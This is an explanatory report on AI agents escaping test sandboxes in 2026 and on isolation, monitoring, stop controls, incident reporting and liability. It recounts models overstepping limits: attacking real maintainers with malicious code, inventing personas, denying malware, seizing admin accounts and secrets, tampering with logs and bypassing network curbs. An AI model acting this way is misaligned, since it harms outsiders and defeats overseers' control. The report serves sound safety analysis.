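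5. A separate switch on the network equipment cuts all traffic to and from the physical computer. Neither the agent nor the control program has access to it.

Because the packages are on a disk, the agent has no package server to attack. The disk is read-only, so agents can't leave notes for one another on it or replace a trusted package. Staff can also revoke one run's credential without stopping the other runs.

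The control program still needs a connection to the language model, which probably runs in a supplier's data centre. The control program is therefore an intermediary. It has to be simple, and it must treat the agent's output as text, never as commands for itself. Any file the agent produces needs the same caution, since it could harm the computer it is opened on.

The switch is for when the agent has got past these barriers. Gold, in *What went wrong*, reports that Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants companies to have a manual way to turn off a model's network access in risky tests. In the hospital's design, the switch would also cut the agent off from its language model, so no new commands would arrive. But programs already running could continue, so staff would also need to turn off the computer.

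The design makes some work harder. If a package is missing, the agent can't fetch it and needs a way to report that, and somebody has to add the package to the next version of the copy. The packages will also be slightly out of date, which matters less than usual because nobody outside can reach the machine and it exists only for one run. A malicious package that got past the administrator's checks could still falsify the statistics.

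An agent on a closed network can still work out where it is running. AISI blocked all outside access except through internal proxies to language models, and asked an agent called OpenClaw to explore its surroundings. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the cloud infrastructure. Its clues included domain names in network settings and security certificates. An agent can't do much with such facts while the boundary holds, but they would help it if it got out. The hospital should therefore use neutral names and remove whatever the task doesn't need.

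### What changed after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI took its first emergency measures on 20 July. It blocked ExploitGym, required a small virtual machine for every run in the affected environment, and temporarily blocked all outbound traffic from those runs. In August, it reported that it had paused part of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and tried to break into them.

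AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of hacking tests with seven models. The agents worked inside virtual machines, and none tried to break out, but AISI had deliberately left their internet access open. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Isolating the machines did not prevent these actions because the agents could take them over the internet without breaking out.

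The three organisations have since described these measures:

| Organisation | Internet access | Isolation of the machine | Other measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approved destinations only; high-risk runs get at most a cached service | Virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code | Two separate layers of network control; supporting services isolated, restricted or replaced |
| Anthropic | None by default in hacking tests, apart from the model's own interface | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests | Access keys kept outside the sandbox; escape attempts under supervision before testing begins |
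| AISI | Staff must justify it for each evaluation | Virtual machines, as before | Fine-grained network controls in its simulated networks |

OpenAI uses two layers of network isolation, one in the sandbox and another in the surrounding cluster of servers. OpenAI says it wants to ensure that compromising a single run or supporting service is not enough to give access to the internet. This directly addresses what happened with Artifactory.

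Anthropic's escape test is a more demanding version of the connection check described earlier. The tester has the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's settings, then tells it to try to get out, and to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic wants the test run without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. It now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow these practices.

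Anthropic began a large security effort in April, moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and set its computing clusters to refuse outbound traffic by default. The company concedes that this effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outsiders, which is where its models got online. When it later reviewed its own recent tests, it found no case in which a model had broken out of its sandbox tooling. It did find misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

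These are the organisations' own accounts, and a published plan may not have been fully carried out. On 20 September, 25 days after OpenAI published its plan, one of its agents used name lookups to get around its internet restrictions, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI had apparently not yet applied the principle of two layers to this kind of traffic. It has since added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the bypass, and limited lookups in that environment to a permitted list.

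### Realism against isolation

Some specialists think dangerous tests should have no network connection. Rafe Pilling, director of threat intelligence at a research unit of the security company Sophos, said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* that the right environment for such a model is "completely air-gapped", meaning physically disconnected. Ji suggested to Gold that companies might have to fly engineers to a data centre to plug in on site instead of working through the cloud. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had used no network sandboxing, and thought the attacks were to be expected with the filters off too.

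Their case for physical disconnection is that the test is meant to find out how well a model can break into things, so nobody knows beforehand whether it can get through the software that contains it. Physical disconnection is the only level in the table that doesn't depend on that software having no flaws.

Evaluators reply that a test without internet access can underestimate a model. AISI allowed internet access in its test because real attackers have it, and Irregular gives the same reason. Underestimating a model may cause more harm than a test that goes wrong. A developer who relies on the result could release the model with weak safeguards, and people who misuse it will have internet access.

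This is a good argument for open internet access in some tests, but evaluators used it to justify more than it supports. AISI also says it granted access so that agents could download the tools they needed, and a fixed copy of the packages could meet much of that need. Open access can also make a model appear more skilled than it is, because the model can look up the solution. OpenAI found that most of the cheating in its training runs consisted of finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of the code.

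Fully disconnecting a test is difficult because the developer has to put the model inside the closed area with the systems it is attacking, and the largest models run on specialised hardware in data centres. Anthropic's rule avoids this by leaving one connection open, to the model's interface. This falls short of what Pilling asks for, and its safety depends on the software at the other end of the connection.

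For most tests, a closed network with good copies of packages and web pages is the better choice. Evaluators can reserve open internet access for questions that a closed test can't answer, and use fewer runs with someone watching. Anthropic and AISI have both moved toward this approach. Anthropic will now work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that leave their scope, while AISI no longer grants internet access by default. How often open access is worthwhile depends on how much a closed test understates a model's abilities. Evaluators could measure this by giving the same model the same tasks with and without internet access.

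## How far a model's own restraint can be relied on

When an agent has an open internet connection, the model's own tendency to stay within its scope may be the only thing that keeps it away from a stranger's computer. That tendency comes largely from training, and it can fail. It failed repeatedly in July 2026, in hacking tests that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately ran with the internet open and the developers' filters against hacking switched off.

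### The AISI incident

The agents had to break into three connected simulated networks and retrieve a flag from the last one. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models to compare a new simulated network with an existing one.

In the most serious run, Claude Mythos 5 searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found a small project that belonged to a real programmer. It apparently mistook the project for part of the test and proposed a change with malicious code hidden in it. It then used a second account to pose as another programmer who had reviewed the change. It also emailed the project's two maintainers under invented names, according to Willison's account of AISI's technical report. When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It planned to post support from the second account a few minutes later, so that the two accounts would look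 independent.

The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. AISI stopped all the runs on 28 July, within an hour of its first alert. It found no resulting harm, but says harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

Another agent left public messages on GitHub, offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used these. OpenAI reports that in the one GPT-5.6 Sol run with unsanctioned actions, the model also used a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public, and registered accounts with outside services. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but the setup did not work.

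AISI attributes the behaviour partly to the agents' persistence and the difficulty of the task. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without leaving its scope. This is only a partial explanation, since some agents behaved the same way even when they had what they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also cites open internet access and the lack of monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or using the internet against outsiders, because it had not thought such instructions clearly necessary for models with alignment training.

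The shares in this table are arithmetic from AISI's counts:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

These shares describe what happened in July but are a poor estimate of how often each model would misbehave. The runs were not independent, so the usual margins of error do not apply. An agent that finds a working account created by another agent has one fewer obstacle, so nine runs may represent fewer than nine separate decisions to leave the exercise. The misconfigured prompts could also distort the comparison if one model received more of them than another.

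### Signs that a target is real

AISI could not say when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. Anthropic had faced the same question with the Claude models that got online during Irregular's tests, and in July it compared three of them. The oldest, Claude Opus 4.7, carried on in all four of its runs after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 dismissed its suspicion, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, which was correct. The newest, the internal research model, was the only one of the three that stopped.

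Anthropic wrote that this pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison. In September, it reported results that justified this caution. It had restarted the research model from points in the record of its run, and the model continued the attack in most of these replays. The model's decision to stop in the original run may therefore have been luck.

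Failure to recognise the evidence does not fully explain Mythos 5's mistake. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the original run without the preceding record. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly drew that conclusion from the results of only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also changed the evidence about whether the target was real, just before the model committed itself to uploading its malicious package. With stronger signs of a real system, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%.

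*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap in a simulated replay of AISI's most serious run. During a long task, software periodically condenses the record of an agent's work into a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person and not an authorised target. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the attack.

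Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope when it had about four clarifications, but even with all 16 it attacked or prepared to attack in every replay. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked or prepared to attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. This gap between what the models said and what they did depends partly on the question, and it was clear in just three models when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

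Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's behaviour a form of "motivated reasoning". They collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, and every one favoured concluding that the maintainer was simulated. A common argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers' projects have one too. If the model had merely been careless, some of its errors should have favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was real.

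An operator therefore can't tell how an agent will behave by asking it whether an action would be wrong. In the replays, Mythos 5 could give the right answer and still take the action.

### GPT-6 Astra and later models

AISI also built a wider test to find out whether other models would do what Mythos 5 had done. It has 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a permitted target and a record of earlier failures. Another AI model simulates the surrounding systems, so nothing reaches the internet. The main measure is how often a model tries to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

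In September 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. Järviniemi and colleagues later published slightly different figures for these two models and added six others:

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
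| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

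GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but the last column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to be too difficult. A more capable model with the same inclination might carry it out. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the rate rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to Astra.

A model that never attacks in 300 runs could still have a true attack rate as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence, if the runs were independent. But the runs repeat the same 100 scenarios, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. At a rate of 1%, a laboratory that ran 10,000 such exercises should expect about 100 attempted attacks.

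The models' suspicions about the test can distort the results in either direction. Astra said in 89% of its runs that its tools' responses were fabricated. It may have attacked because it thought nobody could be hurt, in which case the 32% figure overstates how often it would attack on the real internet. Several newer Claude models often suspected that they were being tested for alignment, and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised this suspicion in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests.

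OpenAI's safety overview says Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's results in AISI's tests. But OpenAI and AISI measured different things. OpenAI's evidence includes a simulation based on internal use of its coding tool, Codex, while AISI tested hacking with the filters off. Astra may well be more restrained when writing software than when instructed to break in. If so, a good record in one kind of work is weak evidence about the other.

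In September, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### What an instruction can do

Telling an agent clearly what it must not touch is cheap, and it often works. In Anthropic's replays of the package case, Mythos 5 never stopped by itself. Anthropic then inserted a user message saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope and that the model must not interact with any others. How well this worked depended on how recently the model had read it:

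| Model's turns between the reminder and the harmful action | Replays in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect". After a few turns of its own activity, the model was more likely to continue what it had been doing. In the original run, Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions. If the effect also applies to instructions at the beginning of a task, a rule in the opening prompt could have much less influence by the time it becomes relevant. But the replays began in the middle of an attack, and a model that reads the rule before doing anything wrong may never start one.

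Explicitly forbidding an attack seems to work better than stating that a target is out of scope. The 16 clarifications in AISI's experiment included a statement that the maintainers were outside the authorised targets, but Mythos 5 attacked anyway. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. That is a large improvement, but with so few replays the true failure rate could be from about 3% to 31%.

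The program that runs an agent could repeat the prohibition before each risky action instead of relying on the opening prompt, but it would first have to recognise which actions are risky. The agent may also look for a way around the wording. When Anthropic added a line stating that a server was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 always abandoned its original way of uploading the package, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated one.

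Instructing a model to ask before acting has a similar weakness. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites independent tests, reported in OpenAI's documentation, in which Astra sometimes asked for permission and then continued without a person's approval. When an action needs human approval, the surrounding program has to block it until a person approves.

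### What training can do

Training could in principle make a model stop without a reminder. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning like Mythos 5's has generally decreased across its released models over time, and that Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rates in a new test. It also found that adding more alignment exercises to a model's training reduced such reasoning. This is better evidence that training helps than a comparison of finished models, which differ in many other ways. But Anthropic found no single cause of the biased reasoning, so it can't be sure it has removed the problem.

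The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. In an Anthropic exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. In AISI's scenarios, the two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in 1% of runs or fewer. The tests use different scenarios and count different actions, so both figures can be accurate. Operators therefore can't rely on a near-zero failure rate in one set of scenarios, because the same model can fail often in another.

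In Anthropic's exercise, the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which was true. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% figure to real systems. But Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while it was attacking real systems. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model has written that nothing is real.

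### The dispute over fault

Anthropic originally viewed its cases as closer to an operational failure because of the false statement in the prompt. That statement explains the models' initial mistake but not why Mythos 5 persisted in the replays, and Anthropic has since revised its view. The same argument doesn't apply to the AISI incident, because AISI had deliberately provided internet access.

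OpenAI puts more emphasis on the models. Its technical report on Hugging Face calls their actions unintended, treats the case as a lesson for alignment, and warns that persistence can make misalignment worse. Many of the agents had recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope, which supports this view. But OpenAI had also given them tasks that may have been impossible and a package store through which they could get out.

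Several outside critics put the blame mainly on people. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. She thinks talk of AI "going rogue" obscures the human decisions behind the incidents. She is right that a closed network would have prevented them. But the request alone can't explain the models' behavior, because when AISI asked eight models to hack in the same 100 scenarios, the share of scenarios in which a model attacked outsiders ranged from none to 60%.

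In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules of AISI's prompt but had not broken them. This fits a literal reading of the prompt, which named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not mention the rest of the internet. However, a human tester with a list of permitted targets would be unlikely to assume that other systems were allowed just because nobody had listed them as forbidden. An explicit prohibition also stopped Mythos 5 in only 22 of 25 replays, which suggests that the loophole was not the whole explanation.

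*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) argues that evaluators should treat the test environment as part of the danger. If they don't reliably enforce the scope, an agent may treat a real target the same way as a simulated one. The replays support this and suggest that it holds even when the agent has good evidence that its target is real.

Marius Hobbhahn, head of Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, thinks it is significant that several developers' models have shown similar behaviour. The developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it, he told Scientific American, "and they still can't do it". The newer Claude models' results offer some hope that developers can at least reduce it, but nobody yet knows how those models behave when they don't suspect a test.

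A combination of causes explains the facts better than any single cause. The operators' mistakes made the intrusions possible, and the models' dispositions affected which agents took the opportunity. Responsibility is a separate question. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that people create agents and give them their tasks, so people are responsible for what the agents do. An operator can also close a network connection the same day, but usually has to wait for the developer to train a better-behaved model.

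## Noticing, stopping and reporting an unintended intrusion

An operator can cut off an agent within minutes once somebody notices what it is doing. OpenAI took about eight weeks to discover that its agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal, and another month to tell the Australian government.

### The 2026 incidents compared

Most of the dates in this table come from the organisations that ran the agents. The Medicare dates come mainly from The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) and Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). Accounts of that intrusion give dates that differ by a day.

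| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's cases | AISI | Medicare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First unintended act | 8 May (attempted break-in at OpenAI's package store); 11 July (Hugging Face) | January (the fourth case); April (the earliest of the other three) | 25 July | 18 or 19 June |
| First warning | About 26 May | None known before the review | 28 July | None known before the review |
| Recognition | 20 July | 24 July; August for the fourth case | 28 July | 11 August |
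| Containment | 19–20 July | Hacking tests stopped on 23 July | 28 July, within about an hour | Portal offline by 24 September |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security monitoring | Anthropic, in old transcripts | AISI's security team | OpenAI, in a review of past activity |
| Affected party told | 20 July | 27 July, for the first three cases | GitHub, before AISI published its report | 10 September |

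Only AISI caught its agents while they were still acting against outsiders. Most of the affected organisations didn't notice the intrusions either. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems and made it public on 16 July, but two of the three companies whose systems Claude had entered didn't know until Anthropic contacted them. On 30 July, Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

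### Warnings that did not stop the run

OpenAI had at least three warnings before its agents entered Hugging Face. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged a *port sweep*, a kind of network scan. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

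The third warning came on 5 July, when responders investigating the store's outage found an account and programs that gave the agents administrator-level control of the store. Hacking tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or its significance, although the staff on call had identified it on 27 June.

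OpenAI does not explain the advice of 27 June, but a likely reason is that ExploitGym instructs agents to hack, so a port sweep looked like part of the task. In a hacking test, an alarm for contact with any system outside the test can separate permitted attacks from forbidden ones, which an alarm for suspicious behaviour can't easily do.

AISI was not monitoring the test itself, so the alarm came from its general network monitoring. The security team saw data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, which the agent had used to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. Because AISI had allowed internet access, the same attack over an ordinary connection might have gone on for longer. The unsanctioned actions had started three days before the alarm.

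Anthropic and OpenAI found the other cases by searching old records after the Hugging Face intrusion. Without that intrusion, these cases might have stayed hidden for much longer. OpenAI has since notified "dozens of third parties" about its models' activity, according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, so outsiders have probably never heard of many incidents.

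### What a monitor should watch

Network destinations are the easiest to check. If an agent is supposed to have no internet access, one successful connection to an outside address is enough to raise an alarm. OpenAI's agents reached a public bug tracker just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, more than three days before Hugging Face's server disclosed its secrets. They connected through the package store, so a monitor on their own machines could have missed it. Monitoring therefore also has to cover the outgoing traffic of every intermediary.

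When an agent has permission to go online, as in AISI's test, the destinations it connects to are weaker evidence of an intrusion. A monitor should look for actions that change outside systems, such as creating an account, publishing a package or proposing a change to someone's code. An agent that only needs to download tools has no reason to do any of these.

Third, a monitor can track the use of credentials and raise an alarm when one turns up on an unexpected machine or creates a new account. This kind of alert finally led OpenAI to the problem on 19 July, when its security tool flagged unusual requests connected with the package store's accounts. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. OpenAI also plans to add decoys to its research systems. A decoy might be a password that no task requires, so any attempt to use it shows that something is wrong.

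The monitor for the hospital assistant could be simple. It would raise an alarm at any login to the staff directory, or any message to someone who is neither a patient nor a member of staff.

OpenAI is also expanding its use of automated monitors that examine agents' written reasoning along with their actions. It says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already studied this incident in detail, which makes it an easier test than an unfamiliar one. The method also relies on agents writing down what they intend. These agents wrote very openly about trying to deceive the scorer, but later models may not.

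### Who can stop a run, and how

On 27 June the staff on call had the evidence, but the run continued. At the time, someone had to make a case for stopping a run. OpenAI has since changed the default for when staff are unsure. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment themselves. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

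This rule takes up research time. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory started 20,000 runs a day and its monitor wrongly flagged one in a thousand. Staff would have 20 false alarms to investigate each day, which would take ten hours at half an hour each. Researchers whose runs keep stopping will want a less sensitive monitor, so they shouldn't set it or approve restarts. OpenAI plans to specify who does approve them, which matters because its agents were online again within a day of the restart on 7 July.

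Responding within an hour would have limited the damage at Hugging Face but not prevented all of it. The server exposed its secrets at 04:38 on 11 July, and the credentials were on the message board by 05:04. A pause at 05:38 would have come too late to keep them off the board, but more than ten hours before the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, at 16:07.

OpenAI's actual response on 19 July was much slower. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, took over the server that the package store ran on, and created another administrator account. At 17:34, one of them also solved its assigned task.

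The way to stop an agent must not depend on anything the agent can control. The 956 secrets included credentials belonging to the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't report that agents used them against the tool, but an agent with such credentials might be able to stop its alerts. Agents also substituted versions they controlled for part of the software that ran the test. If staff had sent a stop command through that software, it might not have taken effect.

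A stop control should therefore use separate accounts and equipment, like the network switch in the hospital design above. The monitor's records should be stored where the agents can't write to them. Some of OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs, but none of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the copies its scorers and monitors used.

Staff also need to know everywhere a model is running. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported shutting down all work with the research model's family. Six days later they found and shut down another version that was still in use.

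### What the affected organisation needs

An organisation that finds an intruding AI agent first has to find out whose it is. Hugging Face and OpenAI discovered almost by accident that the intruder was OpenAI's, in an exchange that Willison (2026) highlights in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. On 17 July, OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, it reported finding Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because of the intrusion. In its own investigation, it had also found the name of OpenAI's package store and the same storage account.

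Operators could make their agents easier to identify by publishing the network addresses the agents use and a contact who answers at any hour. The addresses help only while agents take the normal route, because an agent that goes through Tor or someone else's server appears under a different address. The operator then needs searchable logs so that staff can find the run from the time and account name a victim supplies.

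The AI agent's operator and the affected company both have to preserve evidence before they repair anything, because rebuilding a server erases the traces on it. OpenAI kept a copy of the package store's data when it took the store offline on 5 July. The operator also has a transcript of the agent's commands, which investigators of ordinary intrusions rarely get. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts from the public to protect the affected companies, but an operator can still give each company the part of the transcript that concerns it.

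Revoking the credentials an agent has stolen may not be enough. If an intruder has a signing key, like the one OpenAI's agents reused on 19 July, it can keep creating new credentials as staff revoke the old ones, until the system stops accepting the key. The victim needs to know which keys the agent saw, as well as which passwords it used and what it left behind. AISI worked with GitHub to remove material its agents had left behind and to inform the users they had contacted.

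A notice is useful only if it quickly reaches someone who can act on it. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal. According to Infobae, researchers use the address to report weaknesses, and the agency checks it once a day. Staff saw the message the next day, checked that it was genuine and informed the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September. In *Report a cyber security system risk*, Services Australia asks people to report cyber-attacks through a separate government form.

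ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the month-long delay before its email to "validating and investigating the facts". Checking the facts is reasonable, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning first and the details later. Anthropic notified the companies in its first three cases three days after identifying them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitors its tests in real time. He said this had allowed it to inform the state of New South Wales within 48 hours of another improper access.

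OpenAI said nothing publicly about the German wiki incident for weeks, according to Nolan. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that the company acknowledged it only after a press report. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such incidents, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026).

### Reporting duties in December 2026

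No general law requires an AI developer to tell a stranger that its agent has broken into the stranger's computer. The main reporting rules either apply only to very serious harm or put the duty on the victim:

| Law | Who reports to whom | What triggers the duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | The developer, to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of rules protecting fundamental rights | Without undue delay |
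| California's SB 53 | The developer of a very large ("frontier") model, to the state's emergency services office | Death or injury after theft or loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| New York's RAISE Act | A large frontier developer, to a state office | Largely as in California | 72 hours, but the law takes effect only on 1 January 2027 |
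| EU's NIS2 directive, through national laws | The affected provider of essential or important services, to a national authority or response team | Severe disruption or financial loss, or considerable damage to others | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours |
| US critical infrastructure act of 2022 (CIRCIA) | The affected infrastructure operator, to CISA | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours, once CISA's final rule is in force |

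The AI Act covers unintended intrusions in principle, because its definition of a serious incident depends on the harm, not on intent. Copying people's personal data might count as a breach of fundamental rights rules. A voluntary EU code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that carried out most of the Hugging Face intrusion. The exemption is harder to apply to the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, because it was a commercial product.

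The Act has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in critical infrastructure. An agent that looks up statistics would seldom count as high-risk, and the main rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027.

California's law would probably not have covered any of the four cases in the first table. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An autonomous cyberattack qualifies if it does that much harm. The clause on deception applies only when there is evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk, so it probably would not have covered the agents at OpenAI that falsified their transcripts. New York's definition is similar and would probably lead to the same result.

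The infrastructure rules cover an unintended intrusion much better, since a hospital or water company has to report a serious disruption whatever caused it. But a victim can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed, so these rules miss situations like the one after Anthropic's review, when the developer knew about the intrusions and the victims did not.

Australia plans to make reporting of AI breaches mandatory. At a parliamentary hearing in October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that notification was at their discretion and said they would welcome a duty to report, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare case, and it plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

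The recommendation is more cautious than the headlines. The review recommends that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the published review creates no duty and sets no start date. The review also recommends exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses. Near misses are worth including because the alert of 27 June would have been one.

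### Offences that require intent

Computer-intrusion laws usually apply only if a person meant to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. In the Medicare case, it is hard to identify such a person. OpenAI's staff wanted the agent to research medical spending and learned of the intrusion weeks later. The agent chose to get around the refusals, but as the lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age, an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't hold intent or knowledge in law. A prosecutor would have to prove the company's intent or knowledge, which Hattie thinks would be very difficult.

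American law has a similar difficulty. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act includes an offence of recklessly causing damage, but the accused must have gained unauthorised access intentionally. A company that had ignored a clear warning would look reckless, but that alone would not be enough to convict it of this offence.

Nobody has tested these arguments in the Medicare case. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, compiled from other outlets' reports, states that the agent broke no current law and that the Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government has not published the review's findings, so its legal reasoning is unknown.

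The Australian review suggests considering a "failure to prevent" offence. A company would be liable if a model it had developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. The United Kingdom has used this approach against bribery since 2011. A company there can be guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to show that its directors knew. An AI developer's liability would depend on whether it had tested its isolation measures, watched its agents and acted on alerts, which is easier to establish from records than intent is.

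An offence aimed at developers could still fail to cover the party most at fault. Anthropic developed Mythos 5, but AISI ran it with open internet access and the filters off. In Irregular's tests, the contractor controlled the connection and Anthropic wrote the prompt. A fair law would have to account for what each party could reasonably have done.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, wants the companies' executives to be criminally liable, because he thinks the companies are too rich for fines to matter. But harsh penalties could discourage companies from searching their own records, where Anthropic and OpenAI found most of these cases. The review's proposed protection for disclosures would reduce that risk, provided it covers prompt reporting and doesn't excuse the failures that led to the intrusion.

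## How much protection several barriers give together

Network isolation, narrow permissions, monitoring and a model's own restraint can each fail, so operators combine them. Security engineers call this *defence in depth*. How much it helps depends on whether the barriers fail for separate reasons.

Suppose an agent can harm an outsider only if a firewall, a monitor and the model's restraint all fail, and each fails one time in 100 (an invented figure). If the failures are independent, so that one makes the others no more likely, the chance that all three fail together is:

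1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000

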